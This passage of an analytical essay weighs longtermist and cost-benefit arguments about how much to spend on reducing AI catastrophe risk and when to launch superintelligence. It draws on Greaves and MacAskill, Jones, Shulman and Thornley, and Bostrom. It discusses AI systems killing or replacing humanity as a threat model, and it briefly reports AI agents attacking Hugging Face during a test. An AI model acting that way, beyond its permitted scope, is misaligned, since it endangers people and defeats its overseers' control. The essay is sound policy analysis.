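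Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of, and that their argument needs only one option with large enough expected benefits. Society could also pay for research into what would help, or invest the money until someone finds out. If a project has a 51% chance of preventing catastrophes and a 49% chance of causing equally many, its expected benefit is a fiftieth of what it would be if success were certain. On the lowest estimate, $100 spent on AI safety would then save two lives instead of 100, which is still 80 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets would save.

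The objection is stronger if nobody can justify even the 51%. Greaves and MacAskill show what a sceptic would have to believe. If the future holds only 10¹⁴ people, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that the matter is contentious. Given what AI systems did in 2026, a risk of 0.001% looks far too low, but those incidents don't show whether money spent today would reduce it.

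### Tiny chances of vast value

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one and the thousand will die. Philosophers call a theory that always recommends such gambles "fanatical". Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

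Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of gambles, each with a very slightly lower chance of success than the one before but a far larger prize. Anyone who prefers the safe option at the start to the extreme gamble at the end must refuse some step in between, where no prize, however large, would make up for a tiny drop in the odds. That also seems unreasonable, so avoiding fanaticism means accepting a different implausible view.

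They also argue that the odds facing a whole society are less extreme. They estimate that $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and point out that people wear helmets on 35-mile bicycle rides to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death. This is a good answer for governments, but it doesn't help a single donor, whose $10,000 would lower the risk by one in ten billion.

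### What it would demand of people today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument "overshoots". With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million people. With 10²⁴, it is worth ten quadrillion lives, over a million times the number of people now alive. A government that accepted this could justify making its citizens poor for a reduction in risk too small to measure. Most people care only somewhat about whether future generations exist, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democratic government can't base its policy on the argument, and they would base it on the interests of living people instead.

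Greaves and MacAskill reply that morality can limit what people have to sacrifice, and that rich societies sacrifice far less than any plausible limit. They also don't think the far future would justify atrocities, because another policy could nearly always achieve about as much long-term good without them. For example, France could have become a democracy without the Reign of Terror.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if morality is about more than producing the best result, when enough is at stake people ought to choose an option close to the best unless it requires a grave wrong or a severe sacrifice. This can require some sacrifice. Wartime governments, for instance, can ask people to give up luxuries and live apart from their families.

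Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects this principle. He also argues that the non-identity problem allows for the view that one future can be better than another without anyone having a duty to bring it about, at least where the better future would contain different people. Heikkinen argues that the principle can't win over philosophers who deny that small benefits to many people can together outweigh one person's large claim. Greaves and MacAskill answer both objections with examples. Governments clearly ought to have a climate policy, they say, even though it changes who is born. A single British soldier in the Second World War hardly changed anyone's prospects, yet may still have had a duty to fight. They acknowledge that neither example involves letting many identifiable people die, as might happen if money for the far future came out of the budget for bednets.

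### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

The usual longtermist case for slowing AI rests on the astronomical waste argument and the claim that a delay would make a catastrophe less likely. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that utilitarians can't simply combine the two. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that killed or replaced humanity might go on to settle the galaxy themselves. If they did, and if they were conscious or had preferences of the kind that matter morally, the future would still be full of valuable non-human lives.

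Barnett agrees that the deaths of everyone alive would be terrible. But generations already die and give way to people who don't yet exist, and he doubts that replacement by AI would be much worse from an impartial standpoint. He suspects that people who call it an astronomical loss are attached to the human species, which utilitarianism gives them no reason to be. He accepts that other premises could support their argument, such as that AI systems might have no conscious experience or might fill the future with suffering, but he objects that people who want a delay rarely argue for these premises. He adds that delay would also harm living people by postponing the medicine AI could bring.

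Many longtermists share his starting point, so they can't dismiss it. Greaves and MacAskill count conscious digital beings in their estimates of the future population. But they think the value of a future ruled by AI would depend heavily on the AI's goals.

Critics of Barnett make the same point. People share genes and culture with their descendants, so the next generation will probably share many of this one's values, whereas an AI system that took power could have almost any goal. Barnett replies that developers train AI systems on human writing and that nobody knows whether AI's values would be better or worse by impartial standards. Others say that he has the burden of proof backwards, since nobody has shown that AI systems have morally important experiences. Some critics accept that they are partial. They value human civilisation for itself, think the living owe something to the generations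 before and after them, and never claimed to be strict utilitarians.

Barnett's argument defeats the case for delay only if an AI civilisation would on average be almost as good as a human one, or better. A mere chance that AI lives would be valuable is not enough. Suppose an AI civilisation had a 50% chance of being as good as a human one and a 50% chance of being worth nothing. A takeover would then destroy half of the future's expected value instead of all of it. On Bostrom's figures, lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of five million years instead of ten million, which makes no practical difference. Barnett thinks an AI civilisation might be good enough for his argument to work, but he offers little evidence for this, and his critics have little evidence against it.

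His argument also does not apply to a dictator who uses AI to rule people forever, since humans would still exist and suffer.

### A disaster in 2035 and one in 2300

| Whose lives count | Extinction in 2035 | Extinction in 2300 | Permanent tyranny in 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | Most of them die decades early | No direct loss | No direct loss |
| People who will exist whatever we choose (narrow person-affecting view) | Much the same | A loss only for victims who would have been born anyway | Bad only for victims who would have been born anyway |
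| Future people, even if our choices change who they are (wide person-affecting view) | Much the same | Everyone alive in 2300 dies early; no loss for people never born | Bad for every generation that lives under it |
| Everyone who could live (total view) | Nearly the whole future is lost | Almost as great a loss | Bad for every generation that lives under it |

Extinction in 2035 is a disaster under every view in the table. The views differ on how much it would be worth giving up to prevent it, and someone who counts only living people would also weigh the cures those people might miss.

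On the total view, extinction in 2300 is almost as bad as extinction in 2035. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years, the extra 265 years are less than a three-millionth of that time. Preventing extinction in 2035 is still usually more urgent, because only people alive now can do it, whereas people in 2200 could still prevent the later extinction.

The last chance to prevent a distant disaster may come soon. If a regime that hands its power to AI systems in 2035 can never fall, for instance, a tyranny in 2300 might have to be prevented within the next nine years. A longtermist would treat this as an emergency. Someone who counted only people alive today would have no reason to spend anything on preventing that tyranny, unless the regime also threatened people alive today.

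## The case for caution from the interests of living people alone

Someone who counts only people alive today still has a strong reason to prevent a disaster in 2035. Some economists and philosophers argue that, for this reason alone, governments should spend far more on preventing an AI catastrophe. They rely on a method that governments already use to decide whether a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost.

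### The value of a statistical life

Most safety measures slightly lower the risk of death for many people, and nobody can tell afterwards whom they saved. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to reduce their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. The term means the sum a society will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death, not the price at which anyone would agree to die.

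Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to measure the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can observe how people behave. US agencies mainly look at how much more workers earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

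### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000, but the payment protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40. If people face this risk once in the next 10 to 20 years, they could spread the payment over that time and give up roughly 5% to 10% of their income each year.

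They should pay that much only if the money would remove the whole risk. Jones therefore builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of several years, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The last dollar spent on safety should do as much good as the last dollar spent on consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this means that

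s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. With $10 million and consumption of $56,000, it is about 180. For a rough case, Jones assumes a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which he considers cautious:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

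It could therefore be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP on safety.

In the full model, additional spending becomes less effective as the total grows. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk from a danger ten years away, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. The optimal policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

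| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The last row also includes future people, as many as are alive today, and each of their whole lives counts twice as much as the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

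Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. Counting only living people, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, because the risk is tiny or hard to reduce. In the baseline case, this happens if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective. The rough figure of 1.8% is therefore not a true minimum. Adding one future generation raised the average to 18.4% of GDP and cut the share of simulations where spending nothing was best to 15%.

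The high percentages are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. Removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000, and this spending removes just a third of it, worth about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which makes life look ten times too valuable relative to income. If both are measured in years, the baseline assumptions justify no spending for living people alone, because even the first dollars would each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. With one future generation included, the same assumptions justify about 5% of GDP a year. The spending justified in the rough case also falls, to 1.8% of a single year's income, or about $1,000 a person in total.

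The argument still holds after this correction, but only if safety spending is more effective than the baseline assumes. In a talk in August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. At $10 million a life, that sum is worth spending if it saves an expected 10,000 American lives, which requires lowering the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. That is about two and a half times the reduction the spending would achieve under the baseline assumptions.

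Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies very large spending on safety, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop the most powerful AI at all.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones points out that Americans have already made a sacrifice of this size. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they faced a risk of death of about 0.3%, and the economy lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high. In 2020, Jones and two colleagues estimated that people would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of them.

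Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount to spend. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that everyone could see who was dying of Covid and what the restrictions cost. He considers the danger from AI more speculative and says it is less clear what to spend the money on. Lashkari also suggests a comparison with climate change, where he puts current US spending on prevention at about 0.6% to 1.2%, well below the average in Jones's simulations.

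In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) argues that countries are more tempted to let others pay for preventing human extinction than for protection against a pandemic. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction also protects countries that paid nothing.

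### A budget for the next decade

Shulman and Thornley use the same method to assess a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates to calculate a 17% chance of one over the next century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. That would give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

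They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of 330 million Americans, so the package saves about 181,500 of them on average.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
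3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so their share is $517 billion.

The package is therefore worth its cost for living Americans alone, even on deliberately cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

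But this is mostly a case for preventing pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion would go to biological threats, including $122 billion for a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. The pandemic measures also have better evidence behind them. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

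The AI measures are cheap. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, even counting only Americans alive today.

### Why longtermism would play a limited role

Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund every measure against catastrophe that passes this kind of cost-benefit test, but no others. They think the longtermist argument goes too far. It could lead a government to pay scientists to abandon any technology with a tiny chance of ending humanity, or to build sealed underground colonies with residents ready to restart civilisation. Voters would vote out a government that cut pensions and medical care to pay for this.

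They argue that stopping at the cost-benefit test would leave existential risk only slightly higher than doing more for the distant future would, because the best measures for protecting that future also save many lives now. Each additional measure also tends to reduce risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped virus then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories halve the first chance, and early detection halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point.

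Refuges are an exception. A well-stocked bunker would save few of the people alive today, but its occupants might allow humanity to recover. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for refuges if citizens want them for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but they shouldn't press governments to spend more than citizens support. Otherwise, people might fear being sacrificed for the future and refuse to work with longtermists at all.

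This compromise works best if the danger is near. At a discount rate of 7%, preventing a death in 2126 is worth less than 1/800 as much as preventing one today, and hardly anyone alive now would benefit. A cost-benefit test would therefore justify spending on defences against an AI disaster in 2035, but perhaps not against the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### How much do the numbers rest on guesses?

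Nobody knows how effective safety spending would be. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $100 billion if every dollar were equally effective. Shulman and Thornley allow $400 billion for the same reduction in the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. In Jones's baseline case, a 0.1-point reduction would cost about $9.5 trillion. The highest figure is nearly a hundred times the lowest, and none is based on measurements of what past safety work achieved.

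The estimates of risk are also doubtful. Lashkari notes that the wording of a question can change experts' answers, and that critics accuse the best-known survey of asking about AI from the viewpoint of people who already fear it. Uncertainty about the risk is not a good reason to ignore it, since the true figure could be higher or lower than the estimate. But people who are equally unsure whether the money would do any good may prefer to start with small projects to see what works.

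Lashkari also doubts that safety spending is separate from the speed of AI development, because many proposals for making AI safer would also slow it down. Their main drawback would then be that people receive some benefits later or never, which doesn't appear in a safety budget. In an earlier model, Jones considers how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The value of a statistical life also covers only death. It can't be used to calculate how much people should pay to avoid mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few hands, though either could be a disaster for people alive today.

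### What governments spend on asteroids

Governments do not act as if they accept these calculations. Chevalier looks at asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She generously estimates that the US has spent $3 billion on asteroid defence since 2015, including a successful test in 2022 in which a spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She guesses that the programme halved each American's risk of being killed by an asteroid, reducing it by 12 in a million over ten years. That would save about 4,000 Americans on average, at a cost of roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a life ten years from now.

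Her calculation treats an asteroid large enough to destroy a city as if it would kill the whole US population. Counting only asteroids that could threaten civilisation raises the cost to about $1.2 million a life, still far below $7.5 million.

A society can value life highly and still save lives at a low cost, as with a vaccine that saves lives for $1,000 each. The figure suggests neglect only if another billion dollars would have saved lives almost as cheaply, and Chevalier acknowledges that it might not have. Her international comparison is stronger evidence of neglect, because the United States and Europe pay for nearly all asteroid defence.

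She considers two explanations. People may not think extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, or they may want protection but be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely disaster. A 2023 Pew survey supports the second explanation, since 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. The right amount to spend on AI risk is even harder to judge, because experts can't calculate that risk as they can for an asteroid. Chevalier reported in September 2025 that the US government had kept asteroid spending in its plans for 2026 while cutting spending on AI risk.

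### Does concern about extinction need longtermism?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, argues that people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should usually leave the distant future out of their arguments. He cites a forecast of a 50% chance that AI capable of transforming the world would arrive by 2052. If that is right, uncontrolled AI might kill "you and everyone you know". People can care about that without deciding how much their descendants in the year 30,000 matter.

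Alexander thinks that longtermists and thoughtful people who plan only for the next century rarely disagree about what to do. He imagines a choice between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive at the time, but a longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war. He doubts that real choices are ever this evenly balanced. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would save about 7,000 living people in expectation, and charities could save that many for about $30 million. He thinks $30 million spent on preventing extinction would probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

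That expectation may be too optimistic. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, so $30 million has only about a one-in-three-million chance. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive today, spending $1 billion would save 83,000 of them on average, at about $12,000 each. Shulman and Thornley's package costs up to $80,000 per life saved worldwide, on their cautious assumptions, while bednets save a life for about $4,000. A government that routinely pays millions of dollars to save one citizen should therefore fund the package, but a donor who cares equally about everyone alive today would do better to buy bednets.

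Different assumptions can easily change the ranking. If the risk from AI this century is 10%, as Ord estimates, and $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk, saving each life costs only about $120. The true figure would be higher, because some people alive today would die of other causes before the catastrophe. On the cautious figures, preventing an AI catastrophe does more good per dollar than bednets if all future generations together count for more than about twice as much as the people alive now. That requires some concern for future people, but much less than strong longtermism does.

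In a reply to the essay, MacAskill argued that people who count only present lives might agree with longtermists for now, but that the agreement is fragile. As more money goes into preventing extinction, the cheapest opportunities will run out, and each further life will cost more to save. If AI progress slowed and the danger moved beyond the next few decades, people who had joined the effort to save themselves might lose interest.

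MacAskill also worries about disasters that people alive today might survive comfortably. Developers could learn to control AI, and its owners could then use it to make bad values permanent. He thinks this puts a large share of the future's expected value at risk, but a warning about everyone dying soon gives people no reason to prevent such a disaster.

The same warning could backfire. People who learn how powerful AI might become could decide that it offers them an enormously long and happy life, and that the risk of dying is small by comparison. MacAskill expects some of them to conclude that AI should arrive sooner.

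## The case for speed from the interests of living people, and the replies

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from old age and disease. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligent AI might improve it that much. Someone who cares only about people now living therefore has reason both to want AI soon and to fear it.

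### Wealth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much danger faster growth would be worth. He imagines an AI that, for each year people use it, raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. People can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth they have gained.

At $10 million for a person with 40 years left, a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Call this ratio v. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption, but it brings a 1% chance of losing a life worth v times consumption. People should keep using the AI as long as

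1% × v < 10%

so they should stop when v reaches 10.

As in Aschenbrenner's model, life becomes more valuable relative to goods as people get richer, so the ratio rises. How fast it rises depends on γ, which is the same parameter as η in the Ramsey formula. If γ is 1 (log utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%, so people should switch the AI off after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction.

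At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, the risk from the first year of AI is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while the gain is only 10%. An average American should therefore never use it, whatever the value of γ. With log utility, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to taking no risk at all. Jones says he made up both yearly risks for illustration. Nobody knows how to measure the difference between them.

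Log utility also implies that if AI could make everyone infinitely rich at once, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing. With a γ of 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum wellbeing that consumption could bring. Infinite wealth would then justify a one-off extinction risk of one in seven, or about 7% after accounting for how much richer Americans would get without AI.

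### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones then considers an AI that also saves lives. In this version, all the danger comes on the day people adopt the AI. The AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year and may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
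|---|---|---|
| γ of about 1 | 35% | 57% |
| γ of 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| γ of 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Most of the jump in the last two rows comes from the extra years alone. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. With a death rate of 1%, the years ahead are worth 1/(1% + 1%), or 50 years of life today. With a death rate of 0.5%, they are worth 1/(0.5% + 1%), or about 67. Swapping 50 years for a chance at 67 is worthwhile if the chance of dying is below 25%. Another car or a bigger house adds little to a rich person's life, but in the model an extra year is worth as much as any other year, apart from the discount.

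Jones also finds that caring more about future generations can make people accept more risk. If the number of births stays the same and people live twice as long, twice as many are alive at any time. Someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting the future should then accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. But this calculation assumes that people must use AI now or never. If they could get the same cures 50 years later at a tenth of the risk, waiting would be better under Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, though many people alive today would die before then.

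### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks AI development is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics have made. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he asks what would be best for existing people and starts with a simple count of the years they can expect to live.

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that launching it now would kill everyone with probability x. If it doesn't kill them, it cures ageing, and they face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for as long as they live. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if

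(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

The threshold doesn't depend much on the figure of 1,400. With 200 years instead, it would still be 80%. But if AI added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 67%.

Bostrom uses the 97% threshold only to compare launching now with never launching, so it is not a recommendation to gamble. Waiting could still be better than either, just as a patient who would accept a dangerous operation rather than certain death might still wait a year for a better surgeon.

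### How long to wait

Bostrom next assumes that safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%, for an average of 40 years), m₁ the rate afterwards (0.07%) and r the rate at which research lowers the risk. According to his formula, life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

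(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 10.5%, and the threshold is 2.43/13.0, or 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would otherwise have lived to benefit from a successful launch. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to reach 19%.

The table gives the best delay for other cases.

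| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. At 1% a year, people who wait gain almost no safety, and many of them die in the meantime. At 90% a year, the work is nearly finished within two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. Long waits make the most sense at rates in between, when research is slow but still useful.

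The constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but it overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.75% of the world's population, less than a third of the model's rate. If the rate stayed at 0.75%, the launch should wait until the risk had fallen to 6%, which would take 20 years from a starting risk of 50%, instead of 9.4. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay is somewhat shorter than 20 years, but still much longer than in the model.

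### Impatience can work in either direction

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as a year now, but Bostrom also considers people with a pure time preference, who value later years less. If the only benefit of AI is a longer life, the extra years come after today's people would otherwise have died. Discounting shrinks the value of those years but hardly affects the loss from dying in the next decade, so these people should want a later launch.

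If AI also made life much better, part of the benefit would begin at launch. People who discount the future would not want to wait for it, so their best launch date would be earlier. The next table assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The undiscounted figures for better lives follow from Bostrom's formula, and the rest are his.

| Life after a successful launch | Best delay with no discounting | Best delay at 3% a year |
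|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

At this pace of safety progress, the effect reverses once life after the launch is about 23% better than life now.

### Is the thousandth year worth as much as the fiftieth?

The 97% threshold holds only if 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way. Few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, even if they were also given $10,000 to take it.

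He therefore tries a version in which extra years gradually lose value, using estimates from health economics. If life after the launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, the best delay in the 50% case rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. Even these more cautious people would then accept about a 21% risk that the launch kills everyone.

Even his cautious people would take large risks. Leaving discounting aside, doubling their remaining life would multiply its value by about 1.67, so they would refuse the coin flip but accept the same bet if the chance of death were below 40%. The estimates come from research on ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether people would value their ninth century in the same way. If extra centuries soon stopped mattering much, as extra wealth does in Jones's model, the case for speed would be far weaker.

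One view with that result is that a life, like a cup, is full at about 70 years. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people may see little value in extra years because they associate old age with pain and loneliness, which a cure for ageing would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health during the rest. This is good evidence that old people value the next year of their lives, but it doesn't show how much they would risk to be alive in the year 3000.

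### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have built AGI, because researchers could then study the dangerous system itself instead of guessing what it will be like, and could use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again after the easier problems are solved.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for nearly four months, at 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the developers should pause for 1.3 years before deploying the system. If it starts at 20%, nine months is enough. If they could also choose when to build AGI, they should build it immediately in the 50% case and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

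Developers who don't know the risk should let tests guide them. Bostrom models tests that a dangerous system usually fails and a safe one usually passes. In the same scenario, the tests would extend the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In some other scenarios, good results would let developers launch sooner.

The advice to hurry depends on the rates of progress assumed in these scenarios. If having the finished system didn't speed up safety research much, there would be less reason to rush towards it. In the model, the danger also comes at launch, so a system can do no harm while researchers study it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the stage at which Bostrom would have developers slow down.

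A pause also needs someone able to carry it out. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause by using up some of its lead, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, which is too little for a pause of 1.3 years. A pause longer than the lead would need government action or an agreement between countries, and he lists many ways these could go wrong. A government might stop civilian projects but exempt military ones. Chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would leap ahead once the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but most of them apply to his short pause as well as to a long one.

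### Old and young, rich and poor

An average date would suit few people. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to people with different amounts of life left, assuming again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Average remaining life | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99.3% | 4 months |
| 40 years | 97.1% | 9.4 years |
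| 73 years (a newborn) | 94.8% | 14.5 years |

If the only choice is between superintelligence now and never, old and young people should both accept enormous risks to get it. If it can be delayed, their interests differ, because an 80-year-old who waits ten years for a safer launch will probably die before it happens, while a child will almost certainly live to see it.

Young people should be even more patient than the table suggests, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Unless AI would make life better as well as longer, such a person loses almost nothing by waiting until middle age. Bostrom sees a danger of endless delay here, because if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may prefer to leave the launch to the next.

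Wealth matters for a similar reason. People who are poor or ill have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, so Bostrom thinks they should want it sooner. Jones's first model gives the same result. At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, an American with average consumption should never switch the AI on. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much should use it for about five years and accept a 10% risk of extinction.

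Many people think a society should give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this usually favours an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have the fewest years left. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

This argument assumes that the poor would get the treatments. Bostrom notes that new medicines need long trials and then take years to reach the whole world, though he says this about AI just short of superintelligence. If the treatments reached rich countries decades before poor ones, many of the people who most needed an early launch would share its danger but die before they were treated.

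### Living people who care about others

An old woman who loves her grandchildren might want a later launch than would be best for her alone. Bostrom agrees, but adds that her grandchildren love her too and might accept more risk to save her. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this argument covers only people who are already alive. He cares about future generations, and nothing cancels that concern, since nobody in 2300 can want an early launch for the sake of someone alive today. Critics who responded to the online version of Bostrom's paper similarly argued that living people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, just as they want to live longer.

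Häggström also doubts that people want long life as much as the models imply. He expects that the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and people often answer differently once they think of themselves as patients who will die without treatment. But he is right that launching on the basis of what people ought to want would be paternalistic, and a mistake would kill everyone.

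He therefore wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom answered a related complaint by saying that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. This supports calculating the odds but doesn't settle who should decide. That question is harder to avoid because the interests of old and young people conflict, so a company that chooses a date also chooses whose interests to sacrifice. If everyone voted purely from self-interest, they would probably choose a later date than the model's average, since the world has far more young people than old ones.

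### Fates worse than death

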